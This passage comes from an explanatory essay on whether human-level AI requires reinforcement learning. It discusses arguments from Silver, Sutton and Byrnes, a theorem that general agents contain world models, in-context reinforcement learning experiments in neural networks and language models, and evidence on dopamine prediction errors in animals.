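But on this answer, only some ancestor of an individual system needed reinforcement learning, and the system itself can do without it in both training and use. This is a much weaker claim, and can easily become too weak to matter. The mathematicians who worked out long division presumably learned much by trial and error, so by this standard a pocket calculator has reinforcement learning in its ancestry. An engineer can accept this and still plan to train a human-level system on human writing without using a reward.

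A better objection is that copying captures only what the teacher did. If the rewards change, a teacher that is still learning can adapt, but the copy, like a hand-written rule, cannot. So even if copying can replace reinforcement learning during training, the system may still need reinforcement learning once it is in use.

### "The only thing which can"

Fridman asked Silver whether he was surprised that these systems work as well as they do. Silver said reinforcement learning's success didn't surprise him, because "I feel it's the only thing which can, ultimately." He reasoned that people are examples of intelligence, so it must be possible to acquire experience and use it to do better in environments as complex as ours.

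The reason given for the remark shows only that some way of learning from experience works, because brains do it. It doesn't show that this learning depends on rewards. The reason would support the remark only if "reinforcement learning" meant every way of using experience to do better, and then a weather forecaster who improves by comparing predictions with the next day's weather would be doing reinforcement learning.

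Earlier in the interview, Silver gave an argument that does involve rewards. He wanted his Go program to learn from outcomes alone, by trying something and finding out whether it helped. He thought that only by learning this way could a system verify its knowledge for itself. An imitator can't verify what it learns, since it has no way to discover that its expert is wrong.

This supports the middle reading, because each trial needs an evaluation. It doesn't support the narrow reading, because an agent could also verify its ideas by scoring whole policies and keeping the best. Verification needs a reward only when the agent is checking whether an action was good. The agent can check a belief about what an action will do by taking the action and observing the result.

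### The limits of human data

Silver and Sutton's essay is the best-known recent case for learning from experience. Their argument has four steps.

1. Systems that learn from human data can reach a competent level at many things that people do.
2. In fields such as mathematics, coding and science, the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and new discoveries aren't in it.
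3. Further progress therefore needs data that gets better as the system does. Any fixed procedure for generating data will soon fall behind.
4. A system's own experience is data of this kind.

They use a historical example to illustrate the danger of relying on human thought. An AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. To get beyond each way of thinking, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and change their principles in light of the results.

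Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions. If an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, a system that learns from the ratings will never discover a good cake that the expert wrongly expects to be bad. Someone who has eaten the cake can give a better reward. Silver and Sutton call such rewards *grounded*, and their examples include exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide measurements.

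Silver and Sutton explain how to build *superhuman* systems, and they grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities. If a human-level system only has to match people across most intellectual tasks, their argument leaves open whether imitation could get there. The argument is stronger under the stricter standard that the opening section attributed to Hassabis, which requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. People went from explaining the world through spirits to developing quantum mechanics, and a system confined to what others have already written couldn't match that.

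Silver has since said, in a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum reported by Physics World, that giving a machine the knowledge people already have doesn't answer AI's deepest question, "which is how it can learn for itself to solve problems". That may well be the deepest question, but someone could build a system that matches people at most tasks without answering it.

Whether experience has to include rewards depends on what the system learns from. If it learns from its own attempts, as with AlphaProof's hundred million proofs, something must separate the good attempts from the bad, or the system will only learn to do what it already does. A coin-tossing agent that imitates its own unfiltered episodes, for example, will keep averaging 1.29. Evaluation is essential here, so this part of the argument supports the middle reading. But if the system learns from what the world did in response,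 no evaluation is needed. Physicists gave up Newtonian mechanics for fast-moving objects because its predictions failed, and a failed prediction is informative whether or not anyone is rewarded. The historical example supports learning from interaction, but not reward-driven learning in particular.

Silver and Sutton don't require a particular algorithm either. In a footnote, they define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and they allow it to adapt by any means, including in-context learning. This definition is close to the middle reading. It also means that a coding model that runs its program, sees a test fail and tries a different approach is using a reinforcement learning algorithm, even if its weights never change.

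### A world too large to learn in advance

Sutton also makes an argument about use rather than training data. It rests on the big world hypothesis from the opening section, that an agent must keep learning because its world is far too complex for it.

A small example shows why this can be true even of a world that follows a fixed pattern. Suppose the temperature is 4 degrees all winter and 20 all summer, and an agent can store only one number, its guess for the next day's temperature. A fixed guess of 12 is wrong by 8 degrees every day, and no other fixed guess has a smaller average error. An agent that moves its guess halfway towards each day's temperature is wrong by 16 degrees on the first day of summer but by only 1 degree four days later. An agent with a calendar and room for two numbers wouldn't have to learn. The first agent needs to keep learning because it is small compared with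 its world, as any system we can build will be.

The agent with one number improves without rewards, so Sutton needs another premise to argue for reinforcement learning. He gave one in his interview with Patel, where he said that supervised learning requires examples of the right action and that nobody provides them in normal life. An agent sees only what happens next. That is enough for learning predictions, because the agent can compare what it expected with what it saw. But something has to define which actions are right, and in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that gets reward. He thinks that animals accordingly have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation.

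The premise is plausible, but an agent that already knows its goal can be an exception. It can learn just to predict what its actions will do, and then use those predictions to plan. If its goal is to keep a house at 20 degrees, and it keeps revising its model of how the heating works, it can choose good settings without a reward for any of them. The agent needs rewards when it can't tell from its model and its instructions how good an outcome will be.

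Sutton's example of what a world model should contain is of this second kind. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a talk Sutton gave on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. He criticised people who treat world models as low-level physics simulators, and said that a model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Probably no one could learn to answer this without having been happy or unhappy in various situations. An agent that learns such a model is learning from evaluated trials, so it counts as reinforcement learning on the middle reading, but it may never use the updates that define the narrow one.

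In the same talk Sutton said that a truly general AI should learn at runtime as a baby does, using only actions, observations and rewards. In his proposed design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), the agent sets its own subproblems. For each feature of the world that matters to it, the agent learns a skill for bringing that feature about, and it then plans in large steps made of these skills. Sutton admitted that nobody can build OaK yet, and said that artificial general intelligence might take five, ten or even twenty years. OaK is therefore a proposal for how reward-driven learning could work in a big world, but it isn't yet evidence that no other method would.

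In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton put the case for learning in use more bluntly, saying that "All learning is continual." He told Patel that language models fail this standard because nothing surprises them, meaning that a model doesn't change when a person's reply differs from what it would have predicted. Patel answered that a model can detect halfway through a mathematics problem that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton wasn't persuaded, though the footnote in his essay with Silver seems to allow for something like this, as long as the model is responding to feedback from its environment. Whether language models already learn in use therefore depends partly on whether learning has to change the weights.

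### Can a copy learn as its teacher learned?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that it does, and he makes the most specific claim about which kind of learning a capable AI will need. In his view, the human brain combines a world model with a variety of *actor-critic* reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect. When an outcome is better than the critic predicted, the difference strengthens the actor's choice and raises the critic's estimate. In the two-decision problem, if the critic predicts 1.29 and the return is 1.8, the update would strengthen waiting and playing safe in proportion to the difference, 0.51.

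Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a network can't learn continual learning by imitating people. Engineers freeze the network's weights when imitation learning ends. So to act like a person who is still learning, the network would have to reproduce, using only its temporary internal activity, what happens as another learner's weights change over millions of steps.

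This is possible in principle for a small learner. A Q-learning agent for the two-decision problem keeps four estimates, and a network that reads a log of the agent's history could update the same four estimates as it reads. *Reinforcement learning that arises without being used in training* describes networks that do something similar. But Byrnes is talking about learners that have far more to keep track of.

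His main illustration is a thought experiment in which engineers train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) or anything that depends on it. They then include linear algebra textbooks in the model's input and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. The model processes its input through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token, and each layer can build only on the layers below. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, so the model runs out of layers. He thinks writing notes doesn't help, because the model has to read them with the same unchanged weights, and they are as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. A human student would take weeks over the same books, but her brain would change as she read, so she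 might come to understand pages that meant nothing to her at first.

A commenter on the post disputed the part about notes. When a model writes down a conclusion from its last layer, that conclusion becomes input to its first layer at the next step, so a long chain of reasoning can have many more steps than the model has layers. The commenter argued that with enough training, a model might learn to write explanations that suit it better than any textbook does, but conceded that current models are bad at this. Byrnes replied that good textbooks already contain such explanations, and that no possible text could convey eigenvectors to a model that had never seen linear algebra. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment, so for now both sides rely on intuitions about how much a fixed network can do with a long text.

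Another commenter pointed to a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes didn't think this was real continual learning. He left open whether a system that repeatedly retrains a language model on what the model has recently worked out might succeed. If it did, he said, the learning would come from the retraining program, not from imitation.

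If Byrnes is right about all of this, a system able to master new fields has to change its weights as it works, but it doesn't follow that rewards must drive the changes. The student with her textbooks learns mostly by making sense of what she reads, which looks more like prediction than trial and error. Rewards may explain why she keeps reading, or why she tries one approach before another, but the argument about frozen weights doesn't concern those choices. The case for actor-critic learning rests on a separate premise, that brains work this way and that nothing very different would do. If that premise is true, Byrnes has an argument for the narrow reading, in both training and use, which none of the arguments from Silver and Sutton provides. But studying brains can show only that the method works, not that it is the only one that would.

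### What general competence implies

All of these arguments contain a step from how it has been done to how it must be done. A theorem could avoid that step, and there is one about another ingredient of intelligence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment.

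*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several things that people call "world models", including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term specifically for an approximation of the probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

They make these assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
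- The agent can see which state it is in.
- Every state can be reached from every other.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of conditions, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and in the next step be at the sink", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of conditions in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem then says that someone who can observe the agent's choices, and nothing else, can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability with

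|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 100, and about 0.007 at depth 10,000.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the two-decision problem restarts after every episode, and we want to infer from the agent's behaviour how often the gamble in B pays off. We give it this goal: "Either take first, and then win at most k of your next ten gambles, or wait first, and then win more than k of them." The agent's first action shows which alternative it treats as more likely. A perfect agent waits when k is 2, because winning more than twice has a probability of 0.62, and takes when k is 3, because winning at most three times has a probability of 0.65. It switches at k = 3, so we estimate that the gamble pays off 3 times in 10. The agent couldn't have chosen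 well without information about the odds, and we recovered that information without looking inside it. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error depends on δ. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

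Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. A limit there makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets and then pursues the one it picked has at least half the best achievable chance of success, but we can't infer the odds from its choice. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternatives.

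The least realistic assumption is that every state can be reached from every other, since some changes, such as breaking an egg, can't be undone. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model, so the result depends on goals that take several steps to reach. It shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Kim and Lee's AIQI comes close to optimal without a world model, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because AIQI pursues a single reward and the theorem is about agents that can take on many different goals.

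Richens and colleagues summarise a related theorem (Richens and Everitt, 2024) as showing that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model. For example, a forecaster can predict storms from a barometer without knowing which causes which, but if someone jams the needle, only a forecaster who knows that barometers don't cause storms won't be misled.

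### Does any of this prove a need for rewards?

The world-model theorem holds for every agent that is competent enough, however it became so, and its environment has no reward function. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a system trained by reinforcement learning, a distilled copy or Block's enormous table over the others. The agent in the experiment learned from records of random behaviour. Richens and colleagues do say that an agent will need to do some of its learning as it acts where nobody can learn a good model beforehand. Like Sutton's big world, that calls for learning from interaction.

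Different training methods can produce the same behaviour, so the same difficulty applies to any theorem that starts from the behaviour of a trained system. Such a theorem might show that a human-level system must carry certain information or respond to certain events, but not that it was trained in a particular way.

Doing well in different worlds can require an agent to change its actions in response to rewards while it is in use. Imagine two worlds, each with a left and a right button that look the same. In one world only the left button gives a reward, 1 per press, and in the other only the right button does. An agent that ignores its rewards can't tell the worlds apart, so it presses left equally often in both. If it presses left 70% of the time, it averages 0.7 per press in one world and 0.3 in the other. The two averages always add up to 1, so the agent can't average more than one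 half in both. An agent that tries the left button and switches if it gets no reward averages almost 1 in each.

This argument shows that an agent needs reinforcement learning in use, on the middle reading, wherever it can find out what is good only by trying it. It doesn't show this on the narrow reading, because "switch if nothing happens" is a single line of code with no value function and no gradient. It also doesn't apply if the button that gives the reward is labelled. Many intellectual tasks come with such a label, since anyone who sets a mathematics problem can say what would count as a proof. Others don't. For example, a new employee often has to learn what a particular client likes from how the client reacts. A programmer can write the rule for two buttons, but could hardly write one for using feedback in every job that a person can learn. A human-level system would have to acquire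 that ability in some other way, possibly through training that never used a reward.

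## Reinforcement learning that arises without being used in training

A neural network can learn a rule for using feedback, like the one for the two buttons, without anyone writing it. Researchers often study this with *bandit* problems, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. A two-armed bandit has two levers. Each gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, and otherwise gives nothing.

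Here is a very small network that can play. It holds one number, h, which starts at 0, and it pulls left with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−h)). After each pull it updates

h ← 0.8h + c

where c is +1 if the left lever paid or the right one failed, and −1 if the left lever failed or the right one paid.

| Pull | Lever | Result | h afterwards | Chance of pulling left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | pays | 1 | 73% |
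| 2 | left | pays | 1.8 | 86% |
| 3 | left | fails | 0.44 | 61% |
| 4 | right | fails | 1.35 | 79% |

The 0.8 and the two values of c are fixed weights. Only h changes. It is an *activation*, a temporary quantity that the network computes as it runs. If the right lever were better, the same weights would tend to push h below zero.

Training can find such weights. Over thousands of bandits, some with a better left lever and some with a better right one, weights that use the payoffs to choose a lever do better than weights that always favor the same lever. An *outer* learning procedure adjusts the weights across many bandits, and an *inner* one adjusts the activations within a single bandit.

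### When the outer training is reinforcement learning

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used an actor-critic method as the outer procedure. They trained a recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next, on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. At every step the network received its last action, the last reward and the pull number. They then froze the weights and gave the network new bandits.

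The best versions of the network lost less reward than *Thompson sampling*, a standard algorithm that draws a guess about the levers from its current probability estimates and pulls the lever that is best under that guess. They lost more than the Gittins index, an optimal strategy for this kind of problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network did no better than chance, so it had been using the payoffs.

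The inner procedure can be very different from the outer one. In another experiment, one of eleven levers paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid at most 1, in an amount that indicated which lever paid 5. An agent with five pulls averages 20.55 if it pulls the informative lever first and then keeps pulling the lever that pays 5. If it picks one of the other ten at random and stays with it, it averages 7. The network learned to pull the informative lever first. In bandits whose odds shifted during play, it also learned to react faster when the shifts were more frequent, even though its weights were no longer changing.

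Duan, Schulman and colleagues independently trained networks in much the same way in *RL²* (2016). With 5 levers and 100 pulls, their network earned 78.7 on average, about the same as an approximate Gittins strategy (78.3) and far more than random play (49.9). With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned less than the Gittins strategy (438.9 versus 463.7). To find out why, they trained the same kind of network by supervised learning to copy the Gittins strategy's moves, and it then played as well as the strategy.

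This side experiment matters more here than the main one because its outer training did not optimize for reward. The network learned to adapt to payoffs by copying the output of a formula that mathematicians had derived.

### Copying a learner instead of an expert

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea in three steps to tasks for which nobody has a formula.

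1. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each *learning history*, meaning every observation, action and reward from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones.
2. They trained a transformer to predict each action in a history from everything shortly before it, including earlier episodes.
3. They froze the transformer and let it act in new tasks, where it had only its own growing record to go on.

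The second step is ordinary supervised learning. The transformer learns to improve because the recorded agent keeps getting better, so predicting the agent's next action accurately requires predicting slightly better behaviour than the behaviour in its input. When the transformer acts on its own predictions, it does slightly better than before, takes the record of those better actions as input, and improves again.

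In one test, the transformer had to find an invisible goal in a room of 9 by 9 squares, given only its position and whether it had just been rewarded. It learned to find new goals within a single run. It also learned to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, although it had trained on fewer than a third of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions.

Laskin and colleagues used two comparisons to check that the transformer had learned how to learn. They trained an identical network on expert play alone, and it failed to improve in most tasks. They also shortened the record that the transformer could read, and found that the record had to cover two to four episodes for the transformer to learn nearly optimally. Both results are consistent with the ability coming from seeing improvement across episodes. In a bandit test, the better levers had odd numbers in 95% of training tasks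 and even numbers in 95% of test tasks. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, which it could hardly have done by memorising which levers were good.

When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, the transformer learned to improve in larger steps, so it also learned faster than the algorithm it copied. But it can only learn the kinds of adaptation that its histories contain. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the choice of histories as the critical design decision and recommends keeping the moments that show when old information has become invalid.

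Algorithm Distillation still depends on reinforcement learning, because a reinforcement learning algorithm has to produce the histories. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning is necessary could say that the transformer merely inherited the ability from that algorithm.

### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network, the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT), without the learning histories. Each training example contains a record of some actions and rewards from one task, a situation in that task, and the best action there. The record can come from random play. The network learns only to predict the best action.

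A network trained on right answers can still explore, because in use it chooses its action at random with the probabilities it predicts. Suppose that in half of the training bandits the left lever pays 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and in the other half the odds are reversed. If the left lever has been pulled once and paid, it is the better lever in 80% of the training examples with that record, so the network predicts best by giving left a probability of 0.8. It therefore still tries the right lever 20% of the time. If left is pulled again, its probability rises to 0.94 if it pays and returns to 0.5 if it fails.

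*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes this as three implicit steps. The network computes how probable each possible task is given the record, draws one task at random according to those probabilities, and takes the action that would be best in that task. This is called *posterior sampling*, which in a bandit is the same as Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that a DPT does exactly this if it fits its training data perfectly, though for tasks with several steps the proof requires a slightly different form of training.

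On bandits with five levers, the trained DPT matched Thompson sampling. In a dark room with goals absent from its training data, it was given records of random play with an average return of 1.1 and then earned 61.5. It can also do better than the agents in its records. When the levers' payoffs followed a hidden pattern, it learned to exploit the pattern from records of an algorithm that did not use it. The return-conditioned networks discussed earlier have trouble outperforming the agents in their data.

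Lee and colleagues set the bandits' payoffs themselves, so they could look up the best lever and use it as the answer. To see what happens when nobody knows the best action, they used answers from agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and the results were about as good. In that case, the process again includes reinforcement learning, which produces the answers.

In the bandit case, though, no reinforcement learning method contributed to training at any stage. The rewards in the records were only input data, and training did not optimize the network to increase them. The finished network still learns from evaluated trials. Of the four senses in which a system can contain reinforcement learning, it lacks the first (learning that way in training) and has the second (learning that way in use). A designer can therefore build a system that does reinforcement learning without using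 it in training. This also weakens the argument that a human-level AI must train on rewards because it will need to respond to them in use.

These tasks are small. In the dark room, the network has to remember little more than where the goal is, so its success doesn't show that a frozen network could imitate someone learning a whole new field, which Byrnes doubts. The designers also chose the training tasks so that this ability would emerge.

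### Do language models learn from rewards in a prompt?

Nobody wrote the text on the internet to teach a network to solve bandit problems. If a language model trained on that text can solve them anyway, a reinforcement learning procedure can arise inside a network without anyone planning it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for reinforcement learning inside Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. In each episode, the model chose left or right, which earned nothing and led to one of two states, and then chose again for a reward. It often found the best policy within 30 episodes, although the researchers chose at random in the first seven. A version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance.

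To test whether the model was only repeating patterns in its prompt, Demircan and colleagues fitted three formulas to its choices and measured each formula's prediction error. Q-learning had the lowest error score, 2,729. A version that used only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a formula that repeated past actions scored 5,745, which was worse than guessing.

They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, to look for the *temporal-difference error*, the gap that each Q-learning update partly closes. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. When they set that feature to zero, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting a feature unrelated to the error to zero did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

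In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a grid, and predicted them better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. This comparison ties the model's temporal-difference signals to reward. The signals alone show only a way of learning to predict, because temporal-difference errors don't have to involve reward. Demircan and colleagues also found similar signals when the model read a random walk through a network of named points, with no rewards.

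Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, studied whether a language model behaves as if it is doing reinforcement learning. They gave the model a task, scored its answer, and added the answer and score to the next prompt. One task, the Game of 24, is to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The answers improved as the record of past answers and scores grew, and got worse when the researchers shortened the record or left out the scores. They call this a "duck test", meaning that if a process looks and acts like reinforcement learning, it probably is.

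The prompts also told the model either to try something different or to build on its highest-scoring answers, so they contained part of the procedure. The Game of 24 tests used GPT-4.1, a commercial chat model. Companies normally use some reinforcement learning to train such models, so these tests are weaker evidence about what text prediction alone can produce.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a more direct test. They still showed a model its past attempts, but flipped the scores so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst, replaced the scores with random ones, or removed them. In every case, the model improved almost as much as with the true scores. When they tested six models on coding problems with the same past attempts in every prompt, improvement depended on the true scores in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

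The models mostly imitated what they saw. One model reproduced the worst attempt in its record 0.7% of the time when it wasn't shown that attempt, 3.1% when it was shown the attempt without a score, and 2.5% when it was also shown the true, low score. The scores pushed behaviour in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but their effect was at most about 14% as large as the effect of showing the attempt.

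This is good evidence that improvement alone doesn't show a network is learning from rewards. It doesn't refute the other studies, because Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, and none had been trained for this purpose, as the DPT had. Song and colleagues also found that performance dropped when they removed the rewards, so the effect may depend on the model, the task or the instructions. For now, there is a strong case that a network can learn from rewards while in use if its designers trained it to, but it is unsettled whether a network trained mainly on text can.

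### "Behaves as if" and "implements"

A critic could accept all these results and still deny that the networks carry out reinforcement learning. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes research in this area as resting on the hypothesis that a fixed network "implicitly executes an RL procedure" as it turns its input into an output. But a giant lookup table can also adapt to payoffs without executing any such procedure.

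Behaviour can mislead researchers about the procedure that produced it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the network's choices had a pattern that neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning with a world model, even though the outer training used no such model. Wang and colleagues warned that the pattern could have other explanations.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether the theory of the DPT holds for networks that people actually train. A posterior sampler has to meet two conditions in a bandit. First, the order of past results shouldn't matter. Second, its current probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. In the earlier example, left has a probability of 0.8. Another pull of left would pay with probability 0.68 and raise this to 0.94, or fail with probability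 0.32 and lower it to 0.5, and the average is still 0.8. The networks consistently broke both conditions, even when they performed almost as well as Thompson sampling. (Testing the second condition required variants of the DPT that also predict rewards.)

So these networks behave roughly, but not exactly, like posterior samplers. They could still be doing reinforcement learning, because Q-learning also fails the first condition. Its estimate depends on the order in which rewards arrive. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, a reward of 1 followed by a reward of 0 leaves the estimate at 0.25, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.5.

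The evidence needed to decide the matter depends on the reading. On the middle reading, a system has to use evaluated trials to improve, and researchers can test this by changing the rewards while keeping everything else the same, as Kwon and colleagues did. The narrow reading requires something like a value function and an update inside the network. Demircan and colleagues took a step towards showing this by removing a feature, but damage can make a model worse for many reasons. A more convincing experiment would wait until a lever fails, then set the error signal to what it would have been after a reward. If the network updates values, it should then pull that lever more often.

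## What animals and people show

Neuroscientists can artificially produce the brain signal that a reward would trigger in an animal. They make brain cells that release the chemical *dopamine* sensitive to light, then use light to switch them on just after the animal acts. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* summarises many such studies. Animals tend to repeat the action that came before the light, and silencing the cells can stop natural rewards from reinforcing behaviour.

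People are the only undisputed case of human-level intelligence, so it matters whether their brains use reinforcement learning. Most of the detailed evidence comes from monkeys and rodents, because recording from single cells usually requires putting a probe into the brain.

### A light, then juice

The dominant theory is that dopamine carries the temporal-difference error. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, define it as

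δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

where r is the reward and V is the predicted return. This is the bracket in the Q-learning rule without the choice between actions.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and is always followed by a drop of juice with a reward value of 1. We can ignore discounting and assume that each trial halves the difference between the predicted and actual reward.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
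|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| After learning | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

After learning, the animal expects the juice once the light appears. The light is still a surprise because no earlier signal predicts it, so the predicted return jumps from 0 to 1 when it appears.

Schultz and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. At first, most dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing rate dropped well below normal when the juice should have come. The bursts returned when the juice came half a second early or late.

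The match is impressive because Sutton and Barto developed the algorithm in the 1980s without these recordings. But experiments on animal learning had inspired them, so the algorithm was not developed independently of biology. The model also needs a separate adjustable prediction for every moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how brains keep track of a stimulus over time.

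Evidence from people is less direct. Korbisch and Ahmed (2026), in *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, had people reach for targets that gave a reward 0, 33, 66 or 100% of the time. People reached faster when they expected more reward. After they learned the result, their hands briefly sped up or slowed down in proportion to the prediction error. This is what we would expect if dopamine affects movement, but the study measured hand movements, not dopamine.

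### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

A value function normally stores an average. In the two-decision problem, the gamble that gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.3 has a value of 1.5, the same as a guaranteed reward of 1.5. *Distributional* reinforcement learning, which AI researchers developed to improve their agents, keeps many predictions that together describe the whole range of outcomes.

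The predictions differ because each is learned with a different weighting of good and bad surprises. If the two are weighted equally, the prediction for the gamble settles at 1.5. If good surprises count three times as much, it settles at about 2.8, and if bad surprises count three times as much, at about 0.6. A payment of 2 would then be a disappointment compared with the prediction of 2.8 and a pleasant surprise compared with the prediction of 0.6.

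*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) looked for this pattern in mice. In one task, each mouse received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If every dopamine cell used the average, they should all switch from negative to positive responses at about the same amount, but at 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Cells that responded more steeply to good surprises also needed larger rewards before they responded positively, as the theory requires.

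In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Some cells were optimistic, responding to the 50% smell almost as they did to the 90% one, while others were pessimistic, responding to it almost as they did to the 10% one. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, compared with about 3 in total expected by chance. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in part of the primate cortex.

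This is better evidence than the original match in one respect, because the idea came from AI and predicted something about brains that few people would have thought to look for.

### Looking backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, think the dominant theory of dopamine is wrong. They propose that an animal that receives something important searches its memory for the cause, and that dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining.

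The difference is easiest to see in a case where the two directions disagree. Suppose a light comes on 10 times and juice follows every time, but 30 more drops arrive without a light. Looking forwards, the light predicts juice 100% of the time. Looking backwards, a light came before only 25% of the drops. An animal can convert the backward figure into the forward one with Bayes' rule if it also knows how common lights and drops are. (Return-conditioned networks go wrong on lucky gambles because they skip this conversion.)

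Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine in a brain region where support for the prediction-error theory was strongest. Three of the results are especially hard to reconcile with the theory.

- Mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should have been the most surprising, but in every mouse the dopamine response grew with experience.
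- After the researchers stopped giving rewards, mice stopped licking in anticipation of them, yet the cue still produced a dopamine response.
- In a sequence of two cues and a reward, the researchers suppressed dopamine cells from the second cue until the reward. A standard temporal-difference model then learns nothing useful about the first cue. Every mouse learned the task, and the first cue came to trigger dopamine release.

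Jeong and colleagues concede that some other temporal-difference model might fit the data. Theorists can choose which situations an animal treats as distinct, and with enough freedom they can fit almost any data. The tests therefore count only against the usual versions of the theory.

Qian and colleagues later compared extra rewards that came after a different cue with extra rewards that came without warning. The unannounced rewards weakened the animals' original association more. This favours forward prediction, because neither kind of reward follows the original cue, so both should have the same effect if animals simply search backward from rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as similar, so that a reward after either cue would help preserve the association. The reply is reasonable, but it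 depends on an assumption about what animals treat as the same, and Jeong and colleagues had objected to their opponents' freedom to make assumptions of this kind.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports a pattern that both sides have to explain: animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. When the interval is ten times longer, they need about a tenth as many rewards, so the total training time hardly changes. In the juice example, each trial closes half the gap between expected and actual reward, however long the animal has waited. A temporal-difference model could include a learning rate that rises with the wait, but the backward theory implies this pattern without an extra rule.

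The review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but much controversy about how brains compute them. Even the theory of Jeong and colleagues involves errors about how often events happen, and it gives rewards a central role because a reward sets off the search for a cause. So the dispute casts much more doubt on the claim that brains do reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, with a value function and updates, than on the claim that they learn from evaluated trials.

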